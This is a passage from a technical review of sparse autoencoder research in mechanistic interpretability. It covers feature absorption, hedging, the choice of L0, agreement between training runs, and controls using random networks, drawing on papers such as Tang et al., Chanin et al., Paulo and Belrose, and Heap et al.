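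Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that, in general, zero reconstruction loss is possible without recovering any true feature. The encoder and decoder multiply each other, so the loss is not convex (bowl-shaped) in both together. It is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed and, within any region where each atom responds to the same set of features, convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed. Tang and colleagues call this structure piecewise biconvex. Training can get stuck at an encoder and decoder that are each the best match for the other but are not the best pair.

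Tang and colleagues' smallest example has two features at right angles that occur separately and equally often, and an SAE with two atoms, only one of which can be active at a time. Training can get stuck when one atom points halfway between the features and responds to both, while the other is dead (never active). Half of each activation's squared length is then unexplained. Turning the working atom towards one feature reduces the error on that feature by exactly as much as it increases the error on the other, so the average loss stays the same. The dead atom receives no training signal. They prove that training can get stuck in a similar way for every division of the features into groups that an encoder can realise, as long as some group contains more than one feature. Restarting dead atoms is a common remedy. It lowered the final loss in their test on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, but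 this doesn't show that the SAE recovered more features.

These theorems concern an approximate loss that counts only activations with a single feature. The approximation error is at most the square of the average number of active features times the largest squared reconstruction error, so the approximation is useful only if that average is well below one. In Tang and colleagues' own benchmark, the average is about ten. The benchmark uses 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions and SAEs with 16,000 atoms. A TopK SAE matched 84.9% of the true features with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Pulling some atoms towards known true directions during training raised the figure for the remaining features to 87.6%. An SAE with plain ReLU matched none, and its average best similarity was 0.205. A set of 16,000 random directions would reach about 0.15, so the ReLU result more likely reflects a training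 failure in this setup than a general limit of ReLU SAEs.

### A training algorithm with a recovery guarantee

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove recovery for activations that contain several features, provided that no two features occur together often. They assume nonnegative coefficients, nearly orthogonal feature directions and three conditions on how features occur:

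- H1: each activation contains at most s features, and s does not grow with the total number of features, n;
- H2: the average strength of a feature, when it is active, stays above some constant;
- H3: among the activations that contain a given feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n.

A rough argument explains the square root in H3. In the average of all activations that contain one feature, each other feature contributes in proportion to how often it occurs with the first. Because the feature directions are nearly orthogonal, up to n such contributions have a combined length of at most about √n times the highest co-occurrence rate. If that rate is far below 1/√n, the average points almost exactly along the first feature's direction.

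Under these conditions, the data determine the feature directions almost exactly, even when the number of features is unknown. Most earlier uniqueness theorems instead fix the number of atoms in advance. A competing dictionary that meets the conditions can be larger only by splitting true features. Its atoms fall into n groups, and a positive combination of the atoms in each group equals one true direction.

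The limit on co-occurrence is strict. For the 24,576 features in the GPT-2 example, 1/√n is 0.64%. If 120 features were active at random, any particular one would accompany a given feature 0.48% of the time, so even independent features would not be far below the limit. A punctuation feature that is active on every comma accompanies the comma feature more than 150 times as often as the limit allows.

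Chen and colleagues' training algorithm drops the L1 penalty and directly controls how often each atom is active. Each atom's encoder includes an offset, or bias, and lowering it makes the atom active less often. Gradient descent trains the other parameters on reconstruction error alone. Periodically, the algorithm lowers the bias of each atom that is active more often than a target frequency and raises the bias of atoms that are almost never active. The full version, Group Bias Adaptation, sets different targets for different groups of atoms, by default from 10% of tokens down to 0.1%, so that there are suitable groups for both common and rare features.

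The recovery theorem covers a simplified version with one group, a constant bias, random Gaussian feature directions and outputs so small that the atoms do not influence one another. With high probability, every feature ends up with at least one closely aligned atom after a limited number of steps. This requires some atom to start near each feature by chance, so the SAE must be very wide. If three equally strong features are active at a time and the target frequency is 1%, the theorem requires about a million atoms per feature. A few atoms per feature were enough in Chen and colleagues' experiments, because once an atom has learned a feature, it removes that feature from the error that trains the others. The theorem does not restrict the surplus atoms, so someone reading the dictionary could not use it to decide which atoms to trust.

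In a synthetic test with 256 features in 48 dimensions and three features active at a time, the share of recovered features dropped sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached 1/√256, or about 6%. The limit therefore seems to matter for this algorithm in practice as well as in the proof. When half of the features were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the rest, the one-group version also missed many of the rarer ones. The version with several groups still found a good part of the features that were ten times rarer.

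### A general feature and a specific one

Language exceeds any such limit on co-occurrence wherever one concept implies another, as being a comma implies being punctuation. Suppose the earlier atoms for punctuation, p, and commas, c, are orthogonal and have length one, and that a full stop has the activation p and a comma p + c. Replacing c with the merged atom (p + c)/√2 lowers the L1 norm of a comma's coefficients from 2 to about 1.41, just as it did for two features that always occur together. The L1 norm for a full stop stays at 1 and reconstruction is still perfect, so the wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one, however small the weight of the L1 penalty.

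No loss barrier separates the two dictionaries. If the comma atom turns from c towards p by an angle φ, the sparsity penalty for a comma is 1/cos φ + 1 − tan φ, which falls steadily from 2 at 0 degrees to 1.84 at 10 degrees and 1.41 at 45 degrees. Gradient descent would therefore move away from the true dictionary even if it started there. An ordinary SAE encoder can also compute the new codes. With encoder weights of p − c, the punctuation feature is 1 at a full stop and 0 at a comma. With weights of √2·c, the comma feature is 0 at a full stop and √2 at a comma.

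The punctuation feature is now inactive at commas because the comma feature represents punctuation there. Researchers call this absorption. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe a feature that seems to represent US cities but is inactive for New York and Detroit, where features for those cities are active instead. They reproduced the effect with one general feature, active in 25% of samples, and three specific features, each active in 15% of the samples that contained the general one. In a standard SAE, the general feature's encoder acquired negative weights on all three specific features, which is the pattern p − c.

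Tang and colleagues instead explain absorption as one of the points where training can get stuck. That may also happen, but in the comma example absorption is the best solution, so an optimiser that never got stuck would still find it. A TopK rule helps only if it allows enough active atoms. With k = 2, the true dictionary and the wrong one both rebuild everything and have the same loss. With k = 1, only the wrong dictionary can rebuild a comma.

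Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, generalises this result without assuming that any particular process generated the data. The analysis takes the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, with nonnegative coefficients and an ideal encoder, and asks what must be true of every dictionary that no small change can improve. For two features i and j, each of which is sometimes inactive, the condition reduces to

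1 − max(z_j)/mean(z_j) ≤ cos θ ≤ 1 − min(z_j)/mean(z_j).

Here θ is the angle between the two atoms, and mean(z_j) is the average coefficient of feature j over all the data. The maximum and minimum cover only the data where feature i is inactive. Suppose i is punctuation and j is comma. Then z_j is always zero when i is inactive, so cos θ would have to be 1 and the two atoms would be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains two distinct features where one is active only when the other is. After absorption, the two features are never active together, and the condition holds.

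Dorrell tested the condition on an existing SAE for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at layer 8, trained on web text. Among 3,700 sufficiently active features, none of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs violated it. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers, and became more numerous farther from layer 8. There were no violations on English Wikipedia, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for instance, a feature for French loan words was active so widely that a feature for words such as "as" and "like" was never active without it.

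The result on the original data shows that the SAE is near an optimum in this one respect. It is not evidence that the features belong to the network, because a dictionary full of absorbed features would pass the test and a faithfully represented hierarchy would fail it. The test is also lenient enough that hierarchies with rare exceptions can pass. If the atoms are at right angles, a single token satisfies the test when feature j is active there without feature i and its activation exceeds its average, which is close to zero for a sparse feature.

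Adding atoms does not solve the problem. Whenever an activation uses two atoms, a single atom pointing at it would have a lower L1 penalty, because the sum of two vectors in different directions is shorter than their combined lengths. Given enough atoms, the best dictionary has one for every direction in which data lie. If three independent features are each either on or off, that dictionary has seven atoms, one for each combination with at least one feature on, rather than three. Dorrell uses this to explain feature splitting, in which one feature of a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues had seen this with base64, a way of writing binary data as text, when a larger SAE had separate features for its digits and letters. An SAE's encoder may be too simple to compute the ideal codes, so splitting in practice need not go that far.

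The same analysis explains why trained dictionaries contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms. For data that vary along a single line, and with a very small penalty, the optimum has one atom if the variable is at its lowest value more than half the time. Otherwise it has two opposite atoms, one for each side of the median. Such a pair may therefore represent a single frequently active variable, split in two because the code is nonnegative.

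### Fewer atoms than features

If absorption gets worse as an SAE grows, a smaller one might seem safer. Chanin and colleagues show that a shortage of atoms causes a different error, which they call feature hedging. In their simplest experiment, an SAE with a single atom learns from data with two features at right angles. The general feature is active in 25% of samples, and the specific one in a fifth of those, so 20% of samples contain the general feature alone and 5% contain both. If the atom tilts from the general direction towards the specific one by an angle θ, the average squared length that it explains is

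0.20·cos²θ + 0.05·(cos θ + sin θ)².

This is largest when the atom tilts about 13 degrees from the general feature toward the specific one, where its component along the specific feature is 0.24 times its component along the general one. In the trained SAE, the ratio was about a quarter. The true direction is never the best here, because a slight tilt does almost no harm on samples with only the general feature and immediately helps on samples with both.

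Hedging comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty, and it can occur without a feature hierarchy. When Chanin and colleagues made the two features negatively correlated, the atom acquired a negative component of the feature it was not supposed to represent. A positive correlation without a hierarchy caused mixing with a weak L1 penalty but not with a strong one. When the features were independent, the atom learned the more common one correctly. SAEs with two atoms also avoided mixing when the features were correlated but not hierarchical. For hierarchies, Dorrell's conditions also imply that an optimal dictionary with an atom for dogs and none for labradors must include some of the labrador direction in the dog atom.

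No dictionary width avoids both absorption and hedging, though one error can partly offset the other. A Matryoshka SAE requires the first few atoms in its dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own, in addition to the reconstruction by the full dictionary. This counteracts absorption, but it makes those atoms behave like a narrow SAE, which increases hedging. When Chanin and colleagues gave this extra requirement a weight of 0.25 in the hierarchy with three specific features, the two errors almost cancelled. They also found cases in which no single weight corrects every feature.

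To get evidence from a real network, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, an open language model from Google. They then added 64 atoms to each SAE, continued training, and compared the old atoms with those of an SAE that had trained equally long without the addition. If an old atom had contained a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component once the feature has its own atom. At every width from 128 to 65,536, the old atoms differed between the two SAEs more along the directions of the new atoms than along random directions, and the effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below. In one case, the new atom responded to stylesheets in web pages, and the old atom that changed most responded to the HTML attribute that links to them. These measurements show that the direction of an atom depends on which other atoms are in the dictionary, but they cannot identify the network's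 true features.

### Fewer active atoms than active features

Users of SAEs also choose L0, the average number of atoms active per token. Many papers treat this as a trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction, with no single right value, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value. They generated data from five orthogonal features, each active in 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with L0 set to 2 learned all five. When L0 was set to 1.8 (a fractional value is possible because the limit applies to the average over a batch), an SAE initialized at the true dictionary moved away from it during training. The atoms for the other four features each acquired a component of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlations were negative, so were the components.

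A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. When L0 was 11, the SAE learned every feature. When L0 was 18, many atoms were right but others mixed features. When L0 was 5, every atom was wrong to some degree, yet the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is below its true value, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. This undermines the standard comparison of SAEs by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, which at a low L0 would rank the true dictionary below one that mixes features.

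Correcting L0 during training may not fix features that the SAE has already learned wrongly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11, the SAE still learned the right features, but many features stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11. The final dictionary therefore depended on earlier L0 values as well as the final one.

In a real network nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Mixing gives atoms shared components, which should raise this average. In the experiment with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2b, the L0 that this measure indicated coincided with the best results on sparse probing, which tests how well a few SAE features predict a labelled property of the text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most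 SAEs in common use have too low an L0, and the probing results give this some independent support. The measure is less certain, because the true features in the main synthetic experiments are orthogonal, and a network's features may not be. If related concepts have similar directions in the network, a correct dictionary would also have high similarities.

### Agreement between runs, and the limits of synthetic data

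Repeating training from different starting points can expose some of these failures but not others. Where a run gets stuck depends on where it started, so the sticking points that Tang and colleagues describe should make runs disagree. Absorption, however, changes which dictionary has the lowest loss. In the comma example, every well-trained run would return the same two atoms, one of them wrong. In the single-atom hedging example, every successful run would settle on the same tilted direction. Even a run that starts at the true dictionary moves away from it. High agreement between runs can therefore show that optimisation succeeded, but the dictionary may still reflect the objective more than the network.

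Researchers can recognise these errors only because they chose the true features in advance. The synthetic experiments all build activations by adding fixed directions with sparse coefficients, and the researchers decide how many features to include and which occur together. The results show what SAE training does if a model's activations have this form, and Dorrell considers it an open question whether they do. Without known features, researchers must rely on indirect evaluations. Shi and colleagues note that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several of these evaluations.

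If an SAE cannot recover features from synthetic data that fit its assumptions exactly, there is little reason to expect it to recover them from a network's activations, where the assumptions are doubtful. But the size of the error in a synthetic experiment depends on correlations that the researcher chose, so it does not indicate how common or severe the error is in practice. Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence about real networks, because recovering features from data without hierarchies does not test the SAE on hierarchical features, which cause absorption.

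Even a textbook symptom of absorption is ambiguous in a real network. Suppose a feature is active for words that start with S but not for "short", which has its own feature. In synthetic data, this would be absorption, because the general feature is known to be present. In a language model, the SAE may have created the gap, or the network may never have represented the first letter of "short" the way it does for other words. The SAE's loss and its agreement across seeds could be the same in both cases.

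## How far separately trained dictionaries agree

Published figures for the share of features that match between SAEs trained with different seeds range from 30% to 94%. Part of that range comes from differences in how the studies count matches.

### Matching two dictionaries

The order of atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their atoms. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for unit-length atoms is their inner product. The simplest rule pairs each atom with the most similar atom in the other dictionary, though several atoms may then share a match. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The choice of rule seems to matter little, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tried both and got sets of matched features that overlapped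 by about 98%.

The next step is to turn the pairs into a single number. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, take the mean similarity over all pairs,

(1/m) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, b_σ(i))|,

where the a's and b's are the atoms of the two dictionaries and σ is the best one-to-one pairing. Others report the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter version. They pair features twice, once by their atoms and once by their encoder weights, and call a feature shared only if both pairings pick the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a mean, a plain share and a strict share side by side.

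The mean similarity and the proportion of shared features can give opposite impressions of how well two dictionaries agree. Suppose every pair in one comparison has a similarity of 0.69, while in another, half the pairs are identical and the other half are unrelated, with a similarity of 0.15. The second comparison has a lower mean, about 0.58, but half of its features pass the threshold, whereas none in the first do. In one pair of SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features were shared. The average similarity was 0.72 where the two pairings picked the same partner and 0.33 elsewhere, so the overall mean must lie between 0.49 and 0.72. It could therefore be 0.6, which suggests closer agreement than "42% shared" does.

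The threshold is also only a convention. Two atoms with a similarity of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for only half of the other's squared length. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 Small but 0.4 for Gemma-2-2b, because the similarity below which an atom tends to add new information is different in each model.

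### Two results that seem to conflict

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. For a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms per SAE, only 30% of features met the strict rule. The share was 42% for Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model, with 32,768 atoms and 8 billion training tokens. The similarities fell into two groups, with many features having a close counterpart in the other run and many others having nothing similar.

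The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more SAEs were compared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any other. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero. Some unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its assigned partner, at a similarity of 0.27, had a vaguer description involving punctuation and connecting words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

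Song and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. They report a mean similarity of about 0.97 for TopK SAEs on synthetic data and about 0.80 on language-model activations, and argue that researchers should report such a score for every new SAE design.

The synthetic result shows that a TopK SAE can recover a dictionary under nearly ideal conditions, but not that ReLU SAEs are worse at finding features whose strengths are never negative. The 0.97 measures similarity to the true dictionary, although agreement between runs ended up close to it. The data came from 16 true features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and the SAE had exactly 16 atoms. An ordinary ReLU SAE scored 0.63, but two sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6. The ReLU SAE was also at a disadvantage because the coefficients were Gaussian, so half of them were negative. An SAE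 with nonnegative codes needs two opposite atoms for each feature whose coefficient can be positive or negative, or 32 in all.

Song and colleagues also connect TopK SAEs to the uniqueness theorem of Hillar and Sommer. If decoding any k-sparse code and then encoding the result returns the original code, the dictionary meets the theorem's spark condition. Two SAEs that meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct a rich enough data set must have the same atoms. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper, states that training directly optimises for these prerequisites. But the later version notes that nobody can verify from real activations that the data are rich enough, and it treats high agreement as empirical evidence rather than a guarantee.

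The scores on language models are harder to explain by chance. Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms scored 0.82 on the 768-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-160M, where two random dictionaries of the same size would score only about 0.14. Their SAEs with 65,536 atoms scored 0.79 on Gemma-2-2b.

### Where the difference comes from

A good part of the gap comes from the metric. In one comparison on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found that 83% of matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. The mean was 0.82, which implies that between 54% and 83% of pairs were above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's 42% should be compared with a figure in that range, which would be lower if the encoder weights also had to match. The two results probably still differ somewhat after this adjustment.

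The two studies also picked their SAEs differently. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement, so 0.82 is a best case. For TopK SAEs on Pythia, that was the sparsest setting they tried, with 20 active atoms per token. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the number of active atoms rises, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Longer training increases agreement, but Song and colleagues used only 500 million tokens, a sixteenth of what Paulo and Belrose used on the same model.

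Greater width does not consistently reduce agreement. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in wider SAEs on Pythia-160M. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased width from 16,384 to 65,536 atoms on layer 7 of GPT-2, the share of features that reappeared in nearly every run fell only from 45% to 43%. On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, that share rose from 51% to 57% at the intermediate width, then fell to 32% at the largest. Width alone may not explain the Llama SAEs' 30% agreement, because they differed from the Pythia SAEs in both width and model.

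Separately trained dictionaries tend to agree more on frequent features than on rare ones. In a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found a mean similarity of 0.51 for features active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequent ones. Only 127 features were in the rarest group, so at this width rare features hardly affect the overall mean. They suggest that common concepts get a disproportionate share of the atoms. In synthetic data with ten groups of features and too few atoms for all of them, a group ten times as frequent as another got about 22 times as many atoms. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequent features recurred in all nine runs and the rarest in none, but a significant number of their unmatched features were active more often than the shared ones.

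The studies disagree outright about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose report higher overlap for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of atoms had a counterpart above 0.7 in another L1-trained SAE of the same size. Other comparisons point in both directions:

| Comparison | Measure of agreement | ReLU with L1 | TopK or BatchTopK |
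|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | share of features that recur in at least 95% of runs | 81% | 52% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma-2-2b | strict share, 50 million against 500 million tokens | 47% | 29% |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | mean similarity | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues, Gemma-2-2b | mean similarity | 0.57 | 0.79 |

(BatchTopK fixes the average number of active atoms over a batch instead of the number for each token.)

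Dead atoms probably explain some of the reversal. Song and colleagues average over every atom, and they note that their ReLU SAEs on Pythia had more dead ones. If half the atoms were dead and matched at chance level, and the other half matched at 0.8, the mean would be 0.47. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* removes collapsed features before counting, and Gerasimov and colleagues add a training term that revives dead atoms. Ghosh and colleagues' comparison has another weakness, because some of their ReLU SAEs had around 1,000 active atoms per token, compared with 80 or 160 for BatchTopK.

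The live features of L1-trained SAEs are probably more reproducible than those of TopK SAEs, but that doesn't necessarily make them better. In the earlier example of commas and punctuation, a TopK rule with two active atoms left a tie between dictionaries, and the L1 penalty broke it in favor of the wrong one. A penalty that breaks such ties will make runs agree more, whichever dictionary it favors. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that L1 SAEs reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately than TopK SAEs at about the same sparsity, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89%.

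### Dictionaries of different sizes

Agreement between SAEs of one size does not show that an SAE of another size would learn the same features. The eight GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, which range from 768 to 98,304 atoms, are a good test because they agree so well at equal size. Leask and colleagues ask whether any of the eight provides a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that do not break down further.

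Leask and colleagues tested completeness by "stitching", which moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a feature's atom had no counterpart above the similarity threshold, they called the feature novel and added it. Otherwise they used it to replace the similar features in the smaller SAE, since adding it would represent the same information twice. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 were novel relative to the SAE with 768. Adding all the novel features reduced the smaller SAE's squared error by almost 10%. One novel feature responded to "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE reconstructed activations noticeably worse wherever this feature was active. By adding and swapping features, they could move in small steps from 768 atoms to 12,288, with reconstruction improving on average throughout.

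So a small SAE's reconstruction error comes partly from information it misses entirely, not just from features that are too coarse. Using the largest SAE available may not be the solution, because its features may be compounds. To check, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on the atoms of another SAE. It had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. An atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The parts resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

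The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the atoms, much more than four parts could explain if the atoms were random directions, but almost half remains unexplained. The breakdown also doesn't prove that GPT-2 has no separate representation of Einstein. A network might well have a direction for Einstein that lies close to the directions for scientists and for German, and a meta-SAE would break that down too. The experiment shows that the larger dictionary contains regular structure that isn't visible in a list of separate atoms, but it doesn't show which level of description the network uses.

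Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of indivisible features. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Their conclusion doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems, which mostly fix the number of atoms in advance, because each size poses a different problem that could have its own unique solution. With 94% agreement at equal size, these GPT-2 SAEs may come close to a unique solution at a given size, even though their features change when the size does.

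### Which features come back

An overall score doesn't show whether every feature is somewhat unreliable or a minority is very unreliable. To find out, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and 64 active per token. For each feature in one run, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 runs that contained an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature. This fraction estimates the probability that the feature would reappear in a new run. They call a feature stable if the estimate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

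On average, two of these SAEs shared about 75% of their features, by a measure based only on their atoms and not the encoder. About half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. That leaves almost 40% in between, a larger group than the paper's emphasis on the two extremes suggests. In runs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, more training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8%. In GPT-2 SAEs of this size, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10.

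Unstable features were more superficial than stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4%, compared with 32% for stable features. A typical unstable feature responded to words that start with "Tro", while a typical stable feature responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

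Unstable features also contributed less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of features and measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed activations and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it ran on those reconstructions. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), so the test removed four times as many of them as stable features, which more than offsets the difference in frequency. Removing the stable features still did far more damage. This is roughly what one would expect, since training only weakly constrains the direction of a feature that hardly affects the reconstruction error.

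Gerasimov and colleagues claim that individually unstable features are still reliable as a group. In each run, the unstable atoms were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the same number of stable atoms. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also fitted the unstable group in another run almost as well as that group's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one SAE worked about as well on another. They infer that different runs often learn different atoms for the same region, much as any rotated pair of atoms fits independent Gaussian data.

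By their measure, though, unstable atoms still occupy the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the squared length of a typical set of vectors. The overlap between runs is higher than that, but the unstable atoms span so many dimensions that they could differ between runs for reasons other than a choice of basis.

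To show that the proposed mechanism can work, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 25%. The experiment shows that crowding features into a few dimensions makes them unstable, but 25% is too low for the runs to have differed only in their bases for the same plane. If each run had placed 20 atoms at random angles in the plane, nearly every atom would have had a neighbour within 46 degrees in any other run and would have counted as a match. Most of the learned atoms must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

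Gerasimov and colleagues used the same reappearance estimates to try to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled the atoms of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 atoms most likely to reappear, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. On standard benchmarks it did slightly better at automatic description and at predicting labelled properties from single features, and slightly worse on two tests that remove features. A dictionary made of the least reproducible atoms did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

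But during that brief training, some of the pooled atoms drifted towards directions that are less likely to reappear. A few unstable directions apparently improve reconstruction, so an SAE trained on reconstruction tends to relearn them. Pooling also selects for whatever all the runs share, including any error that the objective causes in every run.

### More data

Reconstruction can level off while rare atoms are still converging. Ghosh and colleagues measured this lag by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the reference in many settings, and even at 5 million the gap was modest. Several other benchmark scores fluctuated with no clear trend. But the features kept changing, and for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose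 from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs it rose from 28% to 47%.

Agreement is much higher under a looser count. At 5 million tokens, matching by atoms and matching by encoder weights gave the same partner in the reference SAE for 67% of BatchTopK features, although the mean similarity of the matched atoms was only 0.45. Ghosh and colleagues take this to mean that an SAE learns features with recognisable counterparts early and sharpens their directions later.

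A simpler reason may be that both runs began from the same initial weights. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same position in both dictionaries, with feature 2782 matching feature 2782 and 1507 matching 1507. With at least 16,384 features to choose from, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. The two features numbered 2782 are nearly unrelated, since one responds to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting, and their similarity is below 0.2. A shared starting point could have left just enough resemblance for the matching to pair them. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, which all started from one seed. That shared seed may partly explain the matches between SAEs for neighbouring layers. If a shared seed also contributed to the matches here, the 29% probably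 overstates how well an SAE trained on 50 million tokens would match a reference with a different seed.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that the best solution is unique up to the order of its features and that training finds it, so the theorem can't show that SAE features are identifiable.

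### Reading agreement and disagreement

The similarity between matched atoms from two runs usually understates how close each is to the true atom. If each has a cosine similarity of ρ with the true atom, and their errors are unrelated, their similarity to each other is about ρ². Two atoms that just reach the threshold of 0.7 could therefore each have a similarity of 0.84 with the true atom.

Spare atoms can lower agreement further even when no true features are lost. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, SAEs had 160 atoms for 80 true features. The best match for each true feature had an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Unrelated errors alone would have lowered it to about 0.90. The rest of the drop came from near-duplicates, because each run had several atoms that matched a feature well, and the spare atoms differed between runs. A low score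 for a wide SAE therefore doesn't prove that it has missed true features, but someone with only one run still can't tell which atoms are spare.

High agreement is good evidence that a feature doesn't depend on one particular random initialization. Features that match closely also tend to have similar descriptions. When Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10, the most similar features averaged 8.3 and the least similar averaged 1.7. But agreement can't rule out errors that the runs share, and in absorption the training objective pushes every run towards the same mistake.

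Agreement between runs is also evidence only about the factors the researchers varied. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, gave every run the same text in the same order and changed only the initial weights. A feature that recurs under those conditions may still come from the text rather than from anything the network learned, as with the Wikipedia citation feature in the earlier thought experiment.

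## Controls with random networks, random features and different data

Researchers use controls to test whether a recurring feature depends on what the network learned, changing one part of the setup and keeping the rest the same. They can run the same text through a network with random weights, fix part of the SAE at random values, or train the SAE on different text. If a score stays just as high after the change, it can't be evidence that the replaced part contributed anything.

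### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, using the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
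- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the trained output matrix left in place;
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurs.

The last version is a control that ought to fail, because no word has a consistent representation in it.

Interpretability was measured by scoring automatic descriptions of the features. A language model saw passages with some tokens marked and judged, from a feature's description, whether the marked tokens were the ones where the feature was active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained model and the three versions with random weights had overlapping scores, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Explained variance was also broadly similar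 for trained and random networks, and often far lower for the control.

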